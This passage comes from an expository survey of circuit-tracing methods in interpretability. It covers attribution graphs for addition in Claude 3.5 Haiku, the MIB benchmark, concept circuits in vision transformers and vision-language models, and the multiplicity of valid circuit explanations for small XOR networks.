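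Ameisen and colleagues run this test by fixing the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and letting the later layers respond. Adding a concept's vector at every layer instead could count its effect twice, because a change in layer 2 may already cause part of the change in layer 3. But they typically try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the graph easier to confirm.

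Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test that didn't depend on picking interesting paths. On 20 prompts, they ablated every concept in the graph and measured the effect on each later concept. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. This is good evidence that the graphs identify which concepts matter to which others. Because both quantities were absolute values, the test doesn't show whether the graphs correctly identify when one concept strengthens or weakens another. The researchers also keep attention fixed in their interventions, so these results don't show what happens when changing one concept makes the model attend to different words.

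### How a model adds 36 and 59

Addition is an unusually good test case because the right answer is known and researchers can plot how each concept responds to every pair of two-digit numbers. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced how it reached 95.

The graph has several parallel paths. One computes the last digit. Concepts for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a concept for that combination, which feeds concepts for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the sum with different degrees of precision, and one of their concepts represents a sum of about 92. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is most likely 95.

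The step in the middle of the last-digit path is there for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a concept's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers plus a constant. If we write this input as $h(x, y)$, then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A concept that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although those sums aren't 5. A concept that reads only the two separate numbers can't represent "the sum is 5" in general. It needs intermediate concepts for particular combinations, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup table features.

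To test the paths, they set groups of concepts to the negative of their original activations:

| Suppressed concepts | Effect |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | The model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens, and the last-digit path stays intact |

Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the model's particular answers. The answer of 98 seems to fit the graph well, because the size path still indicates a number in the nineties and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the remaining 9 to itself. But the same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12, and the model answered 91.

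The interventions support the separation between the two paths, since researchers could disrupt either one without much effect on the other. They are weaker evidence of how the last-digit path works when one of its inputs is missing. Suppression made concept activations negative, which never happens in normal use, so no prompt would put the model in that state. The graph also has some independent support. Nikankin et al. had earlier studied neurons instead of transcoder concepts and also found that language models add by combining many rough rules.

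Even in this simple setting, naming the concepts was difficult. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at examples of ordinary text, they thought one concept represented any sum ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They corrected the mistake using plots of all the additions. No such complete list of inputs exists for a concept like "harmful request".

### Same output, different mechanism

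The graph for 36 + 59 describes a replacement model, which can differ from the original model. Without error terms, the 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

Error terms make the outputs match on a given prompt, but not necessarily the mechanisms, as an invented example shows.

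Suppose an MLP has two neurons. One responds to graffiti and writes the vector (1, 0), and the other responds to containers and writes (0, 1). In the training photographs, graffiti and containers always appear together, each with a strength of 1, or not at all. A transcoder could copy the two neurons. But it could also use a single concept with the activation $\max(0,\; \text{graffiti} + \text{container} - 1)$, which writes (1, 1):

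| Graffiti | Container | Original MLP | One-concept transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both transcoders match the original exactly on the training photographs, where only the first two rows occur. If the sparsity penalty sums each activation times the length of the vector it writes, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for two concepts and √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single concept. Training would therefore favour the wrong mechanism. The error term for a photograph with both objects is zero, so the graph doesn't show the problem. But after painting over the graffiti, the original would output (0, 1) and the replacement (0, 0).

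More varied training data would help, but a few photographs of graffiti alone might not be enough, because the lower penalty on the common photographs could outweigh the errors on the rare ones. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that even a CLT with no reconstruction error on its training data could have learned a different function, and would then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The researchers measured how far their local replacement models diverge from the original model by making the same change in both and comparing the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, if the change moves the original's activations by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6), the cosine similarity is 0.8 and the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4.

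The differences grew over the following layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, but their size was sometimes far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this, since it can no longer keep the activations in their usual range.

Larger CLTs reconstructed the MLP outputs better but matched the direction of these effects slightly less well, and their errors in the size of the effects grew more. Lower reconstruction error is therefore not good evidence of a more faithful mechanism. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction. Their squared error was smaller one layer after the change, but errors built up somewhat faster in the largest ones.

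These results seem at odds with the successful interventions in the case studies, perhaps partly because the case studies use a coarser test. They usually change a whole group of concepts and check whether other groups go up or down, whereas a graph also implies exactly how much each concept should change.

### A benchmark for circuits

Researchers had been testing circuits in many different ways, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a shared set of tests, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*). It fixes the models, the tasks and the second prompt for each example, and keeps some of the test data private. Its tasks include the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions. The nodes of these circuits are mostly attention heads and MLPs, so the results don't directly apply to attribution graphs.

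The benchmark also separates two goals that earlier papers had often mixed up. One is to find the components that help the model give the right answer, and the other is to reproduce the model's behaviour, including components that work against the answer. If $C_k$ is a circuit with a share $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk$$

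A faithfulness of 1.2 improves the CPR (circuit performance ratio) but worsens the CMD (circuit-model distance), which is best at 0. Both scores average over many circuit sizes, so a researcher can't improve them by picking a convenient size.

This average gives little weight to circuits small enough for a person to read. Half of the range covers circuits with more than 50% of the edges. If circuits with less than 1% of the edges recovered nothing, they would add only about 0.01 to the CMD, and even 1% of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges is about 325. The scores are better suited to comparing methods than to judging whether a particular small circuit is right.

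EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of two prompts, did best overall among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. Circuits traced with resampled ablation did better than those traced with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues point out that this is unsurprising because the benchmark also uses resampled ablation.

Circuit-tracing methods can be tested on a model whose circuit is already known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete the Mary and John sentences with a particular circuit, then checked whether each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. A variant of EAP-IG scored 0.81. Activation patching of each edge scored only 0.28, below the 0.44 of the random rankings, although it measures the effect that the other methods only estimate. Its score may be low because it takes so long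 to run that it was used on fewer examples. It also tests each edge separately, and the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a public competition on the benchmark in November 2025. Three teams submitted eight circuit-tracing methods. These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better:

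| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Not submitted |
| Only edges with a consistent sign | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The method in the last row recalculates the edge scores on different samples of the training examples and drops edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. It did well on most tasks, but not on multiple-choice questions with Llama. Averaging four methods gave the best CPR scores, such as 2.43 for names in GPT-2 Small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG. Scores this far above 1 mean the circuits favour the right name much more strongly than the model does, so they describe the model as a whole poorly. Arad and colleagues conclude that no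 method is clearly best.

### Are the concepts in the right place?

The benchmark's other half tests concepts instead of circuits. A researcher proposes that some part of the model's activations represents a variable, replaces that part with its value from another prompt, and checks whether the answer changes as expected. For 17 + 25, a model that carries the one should answer 42. If the researcher replaces the "carry" variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should become 32.

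Mueller and colleagues found that SAE concepts were no more accurate as targets for an intervention than individual entries of the residual stream. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma 2 2B, intervening on SAE concepts produced the expected answer in 73% of cases, compared with 84% for individual entries, averaged over the layers. DAS, a supervised method that learns a direction for the variable, reached 95%. People may still find SAE concepts easier to interpret, as the ratings of vision transformers showed.

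The carry variable was much harder to find. Even in the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, DAS produced the expected sum in only 65% of cases. One possible reason is that the model doesn't carry the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, seems to combine the sum's last digit with its rough size instead. A test like this can fail because the method is poor or because the model never used the proposed variable.

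It can also succeed for the wrong reason. More flexible versions of DAS did better than the original in the 2025 competition. For example, when researchers copied a city's continent from one prompt to another in Llama, the original produced the expected answer 75% of the time and a more flexible version 84%. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. The method then performs the computation itself, much as a transcoder can learn a mechanism of its own.

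### Tracing a known mechanism

Another check is to trace a behaviour that researchers have already explained by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this in GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that the model has MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

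Goodfire's researchers trained a CLT with 589,824 concepts, drew a graph for this one prompt, and examined the most influential concepts in it. They then varied the starting year and calculated which years each concept promoted. Some concepts were clearly relevant, including one that promoted years after about 15 and suppressed earlier ones.

Other concepts matched the known mechanism less well. The concept with the largest effect on the answer "18" mainly promoted years after 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, so it worked more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. It also responded to pairs of opposites in ordinary text, such as "pros and cons", and had no clear counterpart in the 2023 study.

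Goodfire presents this as a successful replication, and it does show that a CLT can find relevant concepts without the earlier study's laborious experiments, but it is weaker evidence that the graph recovers the mechanism. The researchers chose the concepts from a single prompt and described ones that were especially clear or interesting. They also compared the concepts' calculated effects on the output, not the results of interventions. As they acknowledge, combining many prompts might have filtered out some irrelevant concepts and given a circuit closer to the known one.

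### How often does tracing work?

Lindsey and colleagues report a success rate of about a quarter, but they judged success by their own sense of what counts as satisfying insight, not by a fixed test. A graph can also be satisfying and still leave out most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues say their published circuits simplify even the part that the graphs capture.

How often the expected intermediate step is found also depends on the prompts. Patel and colleagues found it far more often, but they had written every prompt to require such a step. The rate would be much lower for prompts whose answers depend mainly on where the model attends.

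## What do concept circuits show in image models?

Researchers first traced concept circuits in image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues followed InceptionV1's car detector back to detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. They read these connections directly from the network's weights. A convolutional neuron has a separate weight for each position in the small square it covers, so the weights also show where each part should appear. Windows raise the car detector's activation when they are at the top of the square and lower it when they are at the bottom, and wheels do the opposite.

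This circuit is easy to read because single neurons stand for its parts, but finding it took a lot of manual work. Two methods from 2024 automated some of that work. The Visual Concept Connectome, by Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, takes photographs of one class, finds concepts as directions in each layer, and measures how strongly they are connected. Rajaram and colleagues start from a few example images and score the connections between neurons by multiplying activations by gradients. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) point out a drawback of each. The Connectome's directions don't correspond to particular neurons, so it is hard to say which part of the network holds a concept. Rajaram and colleagues' method produces a single circuit for whatever the examples have in common, which mixes several concepts.

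### Hundreds of patches

Vision transformers are harder to trace than InceptionV1. A convolutional neuron applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so one edge describes the connection at every position. In a transformer, attention can connect any patch to any other, and the connections change from image to image. With 196 patches, two concepts can be connected by 196 × 196 = 38,416 different edges, one for each pair of positions. If 35 concepts are active at each patch, a layer has 6,860 active nodes, compared with 350 for a ten-token text prompt.

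Most methods therefore merge a concept's activity across all the patches into one node. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* justifies this by noting that many patches carry similar concepts. Merging also lets the researchers run one backward pass per concept instead of one for every concept at every patch, which is about 200 times faster and takes a few seconds per image.

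In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in FLUX.1 [schnell], a text-to-image transformer with 1,024 image positions at the resolution they use. Their graphs for image concepts had a median of 10,356 nodes before merging and typically 900 to 1,000 after it. Merging keeps the total contribution to the target the same, but opposite effects at different positions can cancel out. To preserve some of the lost information, they store with each node a map of where its concept was active. One graph still takes about 40 minutes on an H100 processor, and it explains only one concept at one position and one step of the generation.

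### How a vision transformer recognises a Granny Smith

In the residual replacement model, the nodes are SAE concepts in the residual stream, plus error terms, and the edges connect neighbouring layers. An edge covers everything that happens in between, including attention, so the circuit doesn't show which attention head or MLP neuron was responsible. The importance of the edge from concept $u$ to concept $d$ is a gradient estimate:

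$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the class minus the average logit of all classes, and $u'$ is the concept's median activation across the dataset. Suppose a "round fruit" concept has an activation of 3 and a median of 0. If raising its activation by 1 raises that of a "Granny Smith" concept by 0.8, and raising the "Granny Smith" activation by 1 raises $m$ by 0.5, the edge between the two concepts has an importance of 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2.

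To build the circuit, the researchers select the most important concepts in the last layer and work backwards. In each earlier layer, they keep the concepts with the strongest edges into those already selected. Earlier methods ranked a concept by its total effect on the next layer, which can add irrelevant concepts to the circuit. For example, a shadow concept might contribute 0.5 to "round fruit" and 3 to concepts outside the circuit, while a green concept contributes 2, all of it to "round fruit". The older rule ranks the shadow concept higher, by 3.5 to 2, while the new rule ranks the green concept higher, by 2 to 0.5.

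For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the researchers drew a circuit with three concepts per layer. In layers 0 to 5, the concepts are mainly for the colour green. Concepts for round shapes appear in layer 6, and concepts for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a concept that responds only to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the final layer, where it dominates the decision. Many of the strongest edges connect concepts with similar directions, which suggests that the network often carries a concept forward in the residual stream instead of computing a new one.

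The same method can explain a concept inside the network if $m$ is that concept's activation instead of a class score. One circuit leads to a concept in layer 3 that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2. Lines and curves together feed the concept in layer 3. Earlier researchers had found the same steps, from contrasts to lines and from lines to curves, in InceptionV1. The similarity is striking because the two architectures are very different, but it comes from one example.

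The researchers also tested circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and three models: an ordinary vision transformer trained on labels, DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. They replaced ablated concepts with their median activations. These are the faithfulness scores, in per cent:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
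| Random concepts | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Older selection rule, ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| New selection rule, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| New selection rule, corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| The same, with neurons instead of concepts | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the correction drops or rescales some routes in the backward pass. For every model, it improved the circuits more than the new selection rule did. The second, third and fourth rows use the same SAEs, so a low score can come from the tracing method even when the concepts are good.

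The scores are averages over circuits of many sizes, including ones far too large to read, so they don't show that the small Granny Smith circuit preserves 94% of the model's behaviour. The researchers also cap faithfulness at 1, so a circuit that favours the class more strongly than the full model does gets a perfect score. The circuit-model distance in the *MIB* benchmark would penalise such a circuit.

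Two other tests show why the random baseline matters. Removing the best circuits from the supervised model eliminated 99.6% of its behaviour, but removing random circuits eliminated 78.1%. Ablating the circuit's concepts in one layer reduced its concepts in later layers by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The selected concepts affect one another more than random ones do, but much of the reduction would have happened with random concepts too.

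### Separate circuits for one photograph

A circuit traced back from a class score leaves out anything that didn't affect that score. Kwon and colleagues instead start with neurons that respond to the photograph and trace forwards. Each neuron whose activation on the photograph is in the top 1% across the dataset becomes the root of its own circuit. The nodes are channels in a convolutional network and MLP neurons in a transformer.

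An edge has to pass two tests. The first measures how much each neuron $t$ in the next layer falls when the source neuron $s$ is set to zero:

$$S_{\mathrm{NS}}(s \to t) = \frac{\max(0,\; a_t - a_t^{\setminus s})}{\sum_j \max(0,\; a_j - a_j^{\setminus s})}$$

Here $a_t^{\setminus s}$ is the activation of $t$ without the source. If three neurons fall by 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second test compares the images that activate the two neurons most strongly:

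$$S_{\mathrm{SF}}(s \to t) = \frac{|T_s \cap T_t|}{|T_s|}$$

$T_s$ and $T_t$ are the sets of top images for the source and target neurons. If 40 of the source's top 100 images are also among the target's, the score is 0.4. Kwon and colleagues keep an edge only if its first score is exceptionally high and its second is above the average for the layer. They added the second test because one neuron can strongly affect another without any recognisable relation between them.

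This makes the circuits easier to label but may remove real connections. A wheel detector might respond most strongly to bicycles, and a car detector to cars, so their top images might barely overlap even if the car detector depends on wheels. The first score also ignores negative effects, so this method would leave out the one in the car circuit from *Zoom In*, where wheels in the wrong place lower the activation.

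For a photograph of a scoreboard, Kwon and colleagues found 17 circuits in the convolutional network ResNet-50, including separate ones for the sky, flags and a clock. One circuit for a peacock starts with broad blue tones, continues with blue scales and textured surfaces, and ends with the blue patterns of decorative objects.

The circuits were tested by setting all their neurons to zero and measuring the logit on 100 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, the logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 15.66, and zeroing neurons outside the circuits lowered it to 16.12. Across four convolutional networks, the average drop was 8.6 for the circuits and 2.35 for random neurons.

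However, the comparison favours the circuits because they start from the neurons that respond most strongly to the photograph. Setting a very active neuron to zero changes the network more than doing the same to a nearly inactive one. Comparing the circuits with equally active neurons outside them would be a fairer test of whether the connections matter.

Kwon and colleagues also showed their circuits to 33 people. More than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome did. This is good evidence that the circuits make sense to people, but participants can't tell from pictures whether the model uses a connection.

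### A circuit for a school bus

Chen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) instead of SAEs, and trained them on patches and CLS tokens from several vision transformers. CLTs with more concepts, or with more of them active at once, approximated the MLPs better, but their concepts were less consistent in meaning. As a compromise, they chose 6,144 concepts and a sparsity of 35.

For a single photograph, the edge weight is the source's activation multiplied by the gradient of the target's activation. After merging the patches, Chen and colleagues remove nodes that contribute little to the logits and edges that barely influence the remaining nodes. In CLIP, the circuit for a photograph of a school bus starts with colours and textures such as "blue" and "grid", continues with parts such as wheels and windows, and ends with "working vehicle" and "school bus". Wheels and windows also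 fed the car detector in *Zoom In*.

Chen and colleagues compared their CLT circuits with ones made from SAEs of the same size and sparsity, on 50 ImageNet classes. The CLT circuits scored higher on faithfulness and completeness for all three models and at every circuit size. For CLIP, the average advantage was 24.4% on faithfulness and 22.1% on completeness. This doesn't show which kind of concept is better for tracing, because the scores for the residual replacement model rose from 64.9% to 94.1% with no change to its SAEs. The two studies' scores also can't be compared directly, because Chen and colleagues use mean ablation and combine the images of each class into one circuit.

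### Circuits that hold for every image

An instance circuit, such as the one for the school bus, describes one photograph, while a global circuit is meant to describe connections the model uses in general, as the weights of InceptionV1 do for its car detector. Because the virtual weight between two concepts in a CLT is the same for every image, Chen and colleagues can read a first version of the global circuit from the weights without averaging over thousands of instance circuits.

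As in language models, the difficulty is that concepts sharing the residual stream interfere with each other. In ViT-B/16, the stream has 768 numbers per token, while the CLT has 6,144 concepts in each layer, so some virtual weights are large even though they serve no function in the model.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows such a weight in a one-layer transformer. The model reads text in pieces, and when it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the piece "IN" should be followed by "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It does little harm because other routes through the model outweigh it.

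The researchers expanded this model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights and estimated how much each one affected the output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss, which measures prediction error, by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.1. A weight's size was a poor guide to its usefulness, because helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. The helpful weights still outnumbered the original model's parameters. Removing interference can therefore make a global circuit more accurate but still leave it too large to read.

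Ameisen and colleagues proposed TWERA to reduce this interference. They also define a related measure, the expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The result is the source's average contribution through the residual stream, counting only the tokens where the target is active. Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. Chen and colleagues use a simpler factor, the share of cases in which both concepts are active:

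$$\hat w_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_s > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\big]\,w_{s \to t}$$

Four invented photographs show how the three measures differ. The numbers are concept activations, and other concepts keep "freight car" switched off in the last two photographs:

| Photograph | Graffiti | Container | Palm trees | Freight car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted wagon | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Clean wagon | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
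| Painted wall | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beach | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the virtual weights into "freight car" are 0.6 from graffiti, 0.4 from containers and 2 from palm trees:

| Source | Virtual weight | Chen and colleagues | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Container | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Palm trees | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three measures remove the palm trees, which have the largest virtual weight but never appear with a freight car. Chen and colleagues' measure ranks containers first because they are present more often, while the other two rank graffiti first because its activation is higher.

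The example also shows that these global circuits partly depend on the input. Without the photograph of the clean wagon, Chen and colleagues' measure would give graffiti 0.2 and containers 0.13, which reverses their order even though the model hasn't changed. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues noticed that TWERA ranked many connections with extremely small virtual weights highly because their concepts were often active together. A strong edge in a reweighted circuit may therefore reflect the data more than the model.

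### Do the global circuits matter to the model?

Chen and colleagues tested their weighting by ablating ten concepts from a class's global circuit and measuring how often the model still classified photographs of that class correctly. They repeated this for 50 ImageNet classes and compared several ways of choosing the ten:

| Concepts ablated | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
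| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by virtual weight only | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by co-activation only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by both combined | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined measure found the most important concepts in all three models. For CLIP, the drop from 0.60 to 0.22 was far larger than with either measure alone, so the weights contain information about the model that co-activation misses.

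The random row is a weak baseline because most concepts are inactive on any given photograph, so ablating them changes little. The co-activation row is a better baseline because its concepts are active when the class is present. Random ablation raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little, including the combined measure's 0.05 advantage over virtual weights alone for DINO. The test removes whole concepts, so it shows that the concepts matter but not that the edges between them are right.

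The full global circuit is too large to read. To get a smaller graph for one class, Chen and colleagues run the model on photographs of that class, select the most active concepts in the last layer, and repeatedly add the earlier concepts with the strongest connections to those already selected. To compare models, they also add up the edges between each pair of layers. CLIP has dense connections among its later layers, and DINO has strong ones among its early and middle layers. The supervised transformer mainly connects neighbouring layers and already has a "cat" concept in layer 8.

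Chen and colleagues relate these patterns to known strengths of the models, such as DINO's usefulness for tasks that need a label for every pixel. This interpretation is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the connections. They also chose the CLT settings using CLIP and reused them for the other models, so some of the differences between the models could come from how well each CLT fits. The global weights leave out attention, which a vision transformer needs to combine evidence from different patches. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

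### Tracing routes without concepts

The nodes of a circuit can also be parts of the network instead of concepts. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) use attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, as researchers often do for language models. Their method, Vi-CD, shows which parts of the network pass information to which others, but not whether that information is about wheels or graffiti.

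To find the circuit for a class, Vi-CD needs a second version of each photograph. In text, a researcher can change one word, but an object in a photograph covers many patches. Żukowska and colleagues therefore use pictures in which a program has cut out the object and filled the gap with a plausible background. This is less likely to confuse the model than a grey square. The input to a component $v$ is then a mixture of contributions from the two pictures:

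$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\Big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\Big)$$

Here $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ for the original photograph $x$, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is its output when the object is missing. The number $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The program tries removing edges one at a time, and permanently removes those whose absence hardly changes the class score.

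Żukowska and colleagues give all the attention heads in a block a single shared input node, because separate input nodes would still leave too many edges. This divides the number of candidate edges by roughly the number of heads, leaving about 2,000 for a transformer with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. The number of patches doesn't affect this count, since each edge carries the information for all patches together.

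Żukowska and colleagues judge a circuit by the classification accuracy that remains when only its edges carry information from the original photograph. They report that their circuits are faithful and up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also use circuits to defend CLIP against misleading text in images.

The circuit's explanation depends on what the program cuts out of the picture. If the program removes a hummingbird but leaves the feeder, both pictures contain the feeder, so the circuit can omit any part of the network that responds only to the feeder. Graffiti on a freight car would disappear with the car, so the circuit would include its influence, but mixed with that of the wheels and the container. Vi-CD is therefore more useful for finding where to intervene than for discovering which cue the model relied on.

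### Keeping the location

Kim and colleagues preserve location information by giving each concept a map of the pixels that produced it. From each of 50,000 images, they sample one vector per layer, made up of all the activations at one position. They are more likely to choose vectors that contribute more to the model's output, which keeps uninformative sky and grass from dominating the sample. They then find the concepts by clustering these vectors or by training an SAE.

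Kim and colleagues use these pixel maps to label the concepts as well as locate them. For example, if attention has made a "wheel" concept active over a patch of sky, the concept's pixel map should still highlight the wheel.

Each edge in their interlayer concept graph connects a concept in one layer to a concept in any later layer. They chose Integrated Gradients for these edges based on insertion and deletion tests, in which they removed or restored concepts in an earlier layer in order of estimated influence and observed how a later concept responded.

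Unlike the Visual Concept Connectome, which summarises a whole class, the graph can show how the model processes a single photograph. Kim and colleagues use it to compare the main routes in correct classifications, mistakes and images deliberately altered to fool the model. The extra detail means that a reader has to check a pixel map for each node as well as the connections between nodes.

### Replacing Mars with Earth

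Vision-language models take both images and text as input. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. A vision encoder splits the image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 tokens, which a 34-layer language model processes with the words of the prompt. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each of these layers and drew attribution graphs that include the image tokens.

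Researchers gave the model a picture of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet", and did the same with a picture of Earth. With the Mars picture, they then suppressed the visual Mars concepts in the middle layers and activated the visual concepts from the Earth circuit. The later concepts and the output changed to Earth. This resembles the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that the concepts came from images.

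The result supports the claim that these concepts influenced the answer, since the picture and the prompt stayed the same. But Yang and colleagues ran their interventions on a model whose MLPs they replaced with transcoders, so the original model could respond differently. They also grouped the concepts by hand, studied one model, and judged the effects by looking at the outputs instead of measuring a success rate. The circuit doesn't show how the encoder recognised Mars, because tracing starts with the encoder's output.

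Other graphs from the same model suggest that visual concepts remain distinct from verbal ones for many layers. Concepts that combine the two appear only from around layer 20. A picture of Mars activated a "space shuttle" concept although the prompt didn't mention one. When the model had to add a 1 and a 2 shown in a picture, it activated visual concepts for the numeral 3, as if it had done part of the sum with images of digits. Yang and colleagues find it hard to tell whether such a concept helps with the calculation or only represents its result.

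Drawing a graph takes about 20 minutes on one H100, but collecting the examples needed to interpret its roughly 1,000 concepts takes about 20 hours. Many of these concepts are near-duplicates. Yang and colleagues think a cross-layer transcoder might reduce this duplication.

Mazur and colleagues tested their interventions on image generators more strictly in ten experiments, in which people compared pairs of images with and without an intervention, without knowing which was which. In five of the experiments, three people labelled each pair, and their agreement was well above chance. In one experiment, the researchers tried to override the model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing concepts chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing only the target concept. It also destroyed the object less often than changing the same number of concepts chosen because they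 were active at the same time. This second comparison is especially useful because it tests whether the graph's edges help someone choose an intervention, beyond showing which concepts appear together. The researchers examined about 2,000 concepts and drew about 150 graphs to find their cases, but they say they selected a graph because it suggested a testable hypothesis, not because the intervention later worked.

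## Would another analyst find the same circuit?

Two people who trace the same behaviour in the same model may use different example inputs, methods and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and may group the concepts differently. If their circuits differ, one person may have made a mistake. But both circuits may also pass every test, or the model may process the two sets of inputs differently.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

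In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit by removing everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR, and found 85 that did so perfectly.

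Next, they looked for a logic gate that could describe each neuron in a circuit. Often several gates fit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but AND if we set the threshold at 1.5. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

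Starting from an algorithm didn't produce a single explanation either. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps of each algorithm. They tested each match by swapping in activations from another input, as in the test for the "carry" variable, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

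When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

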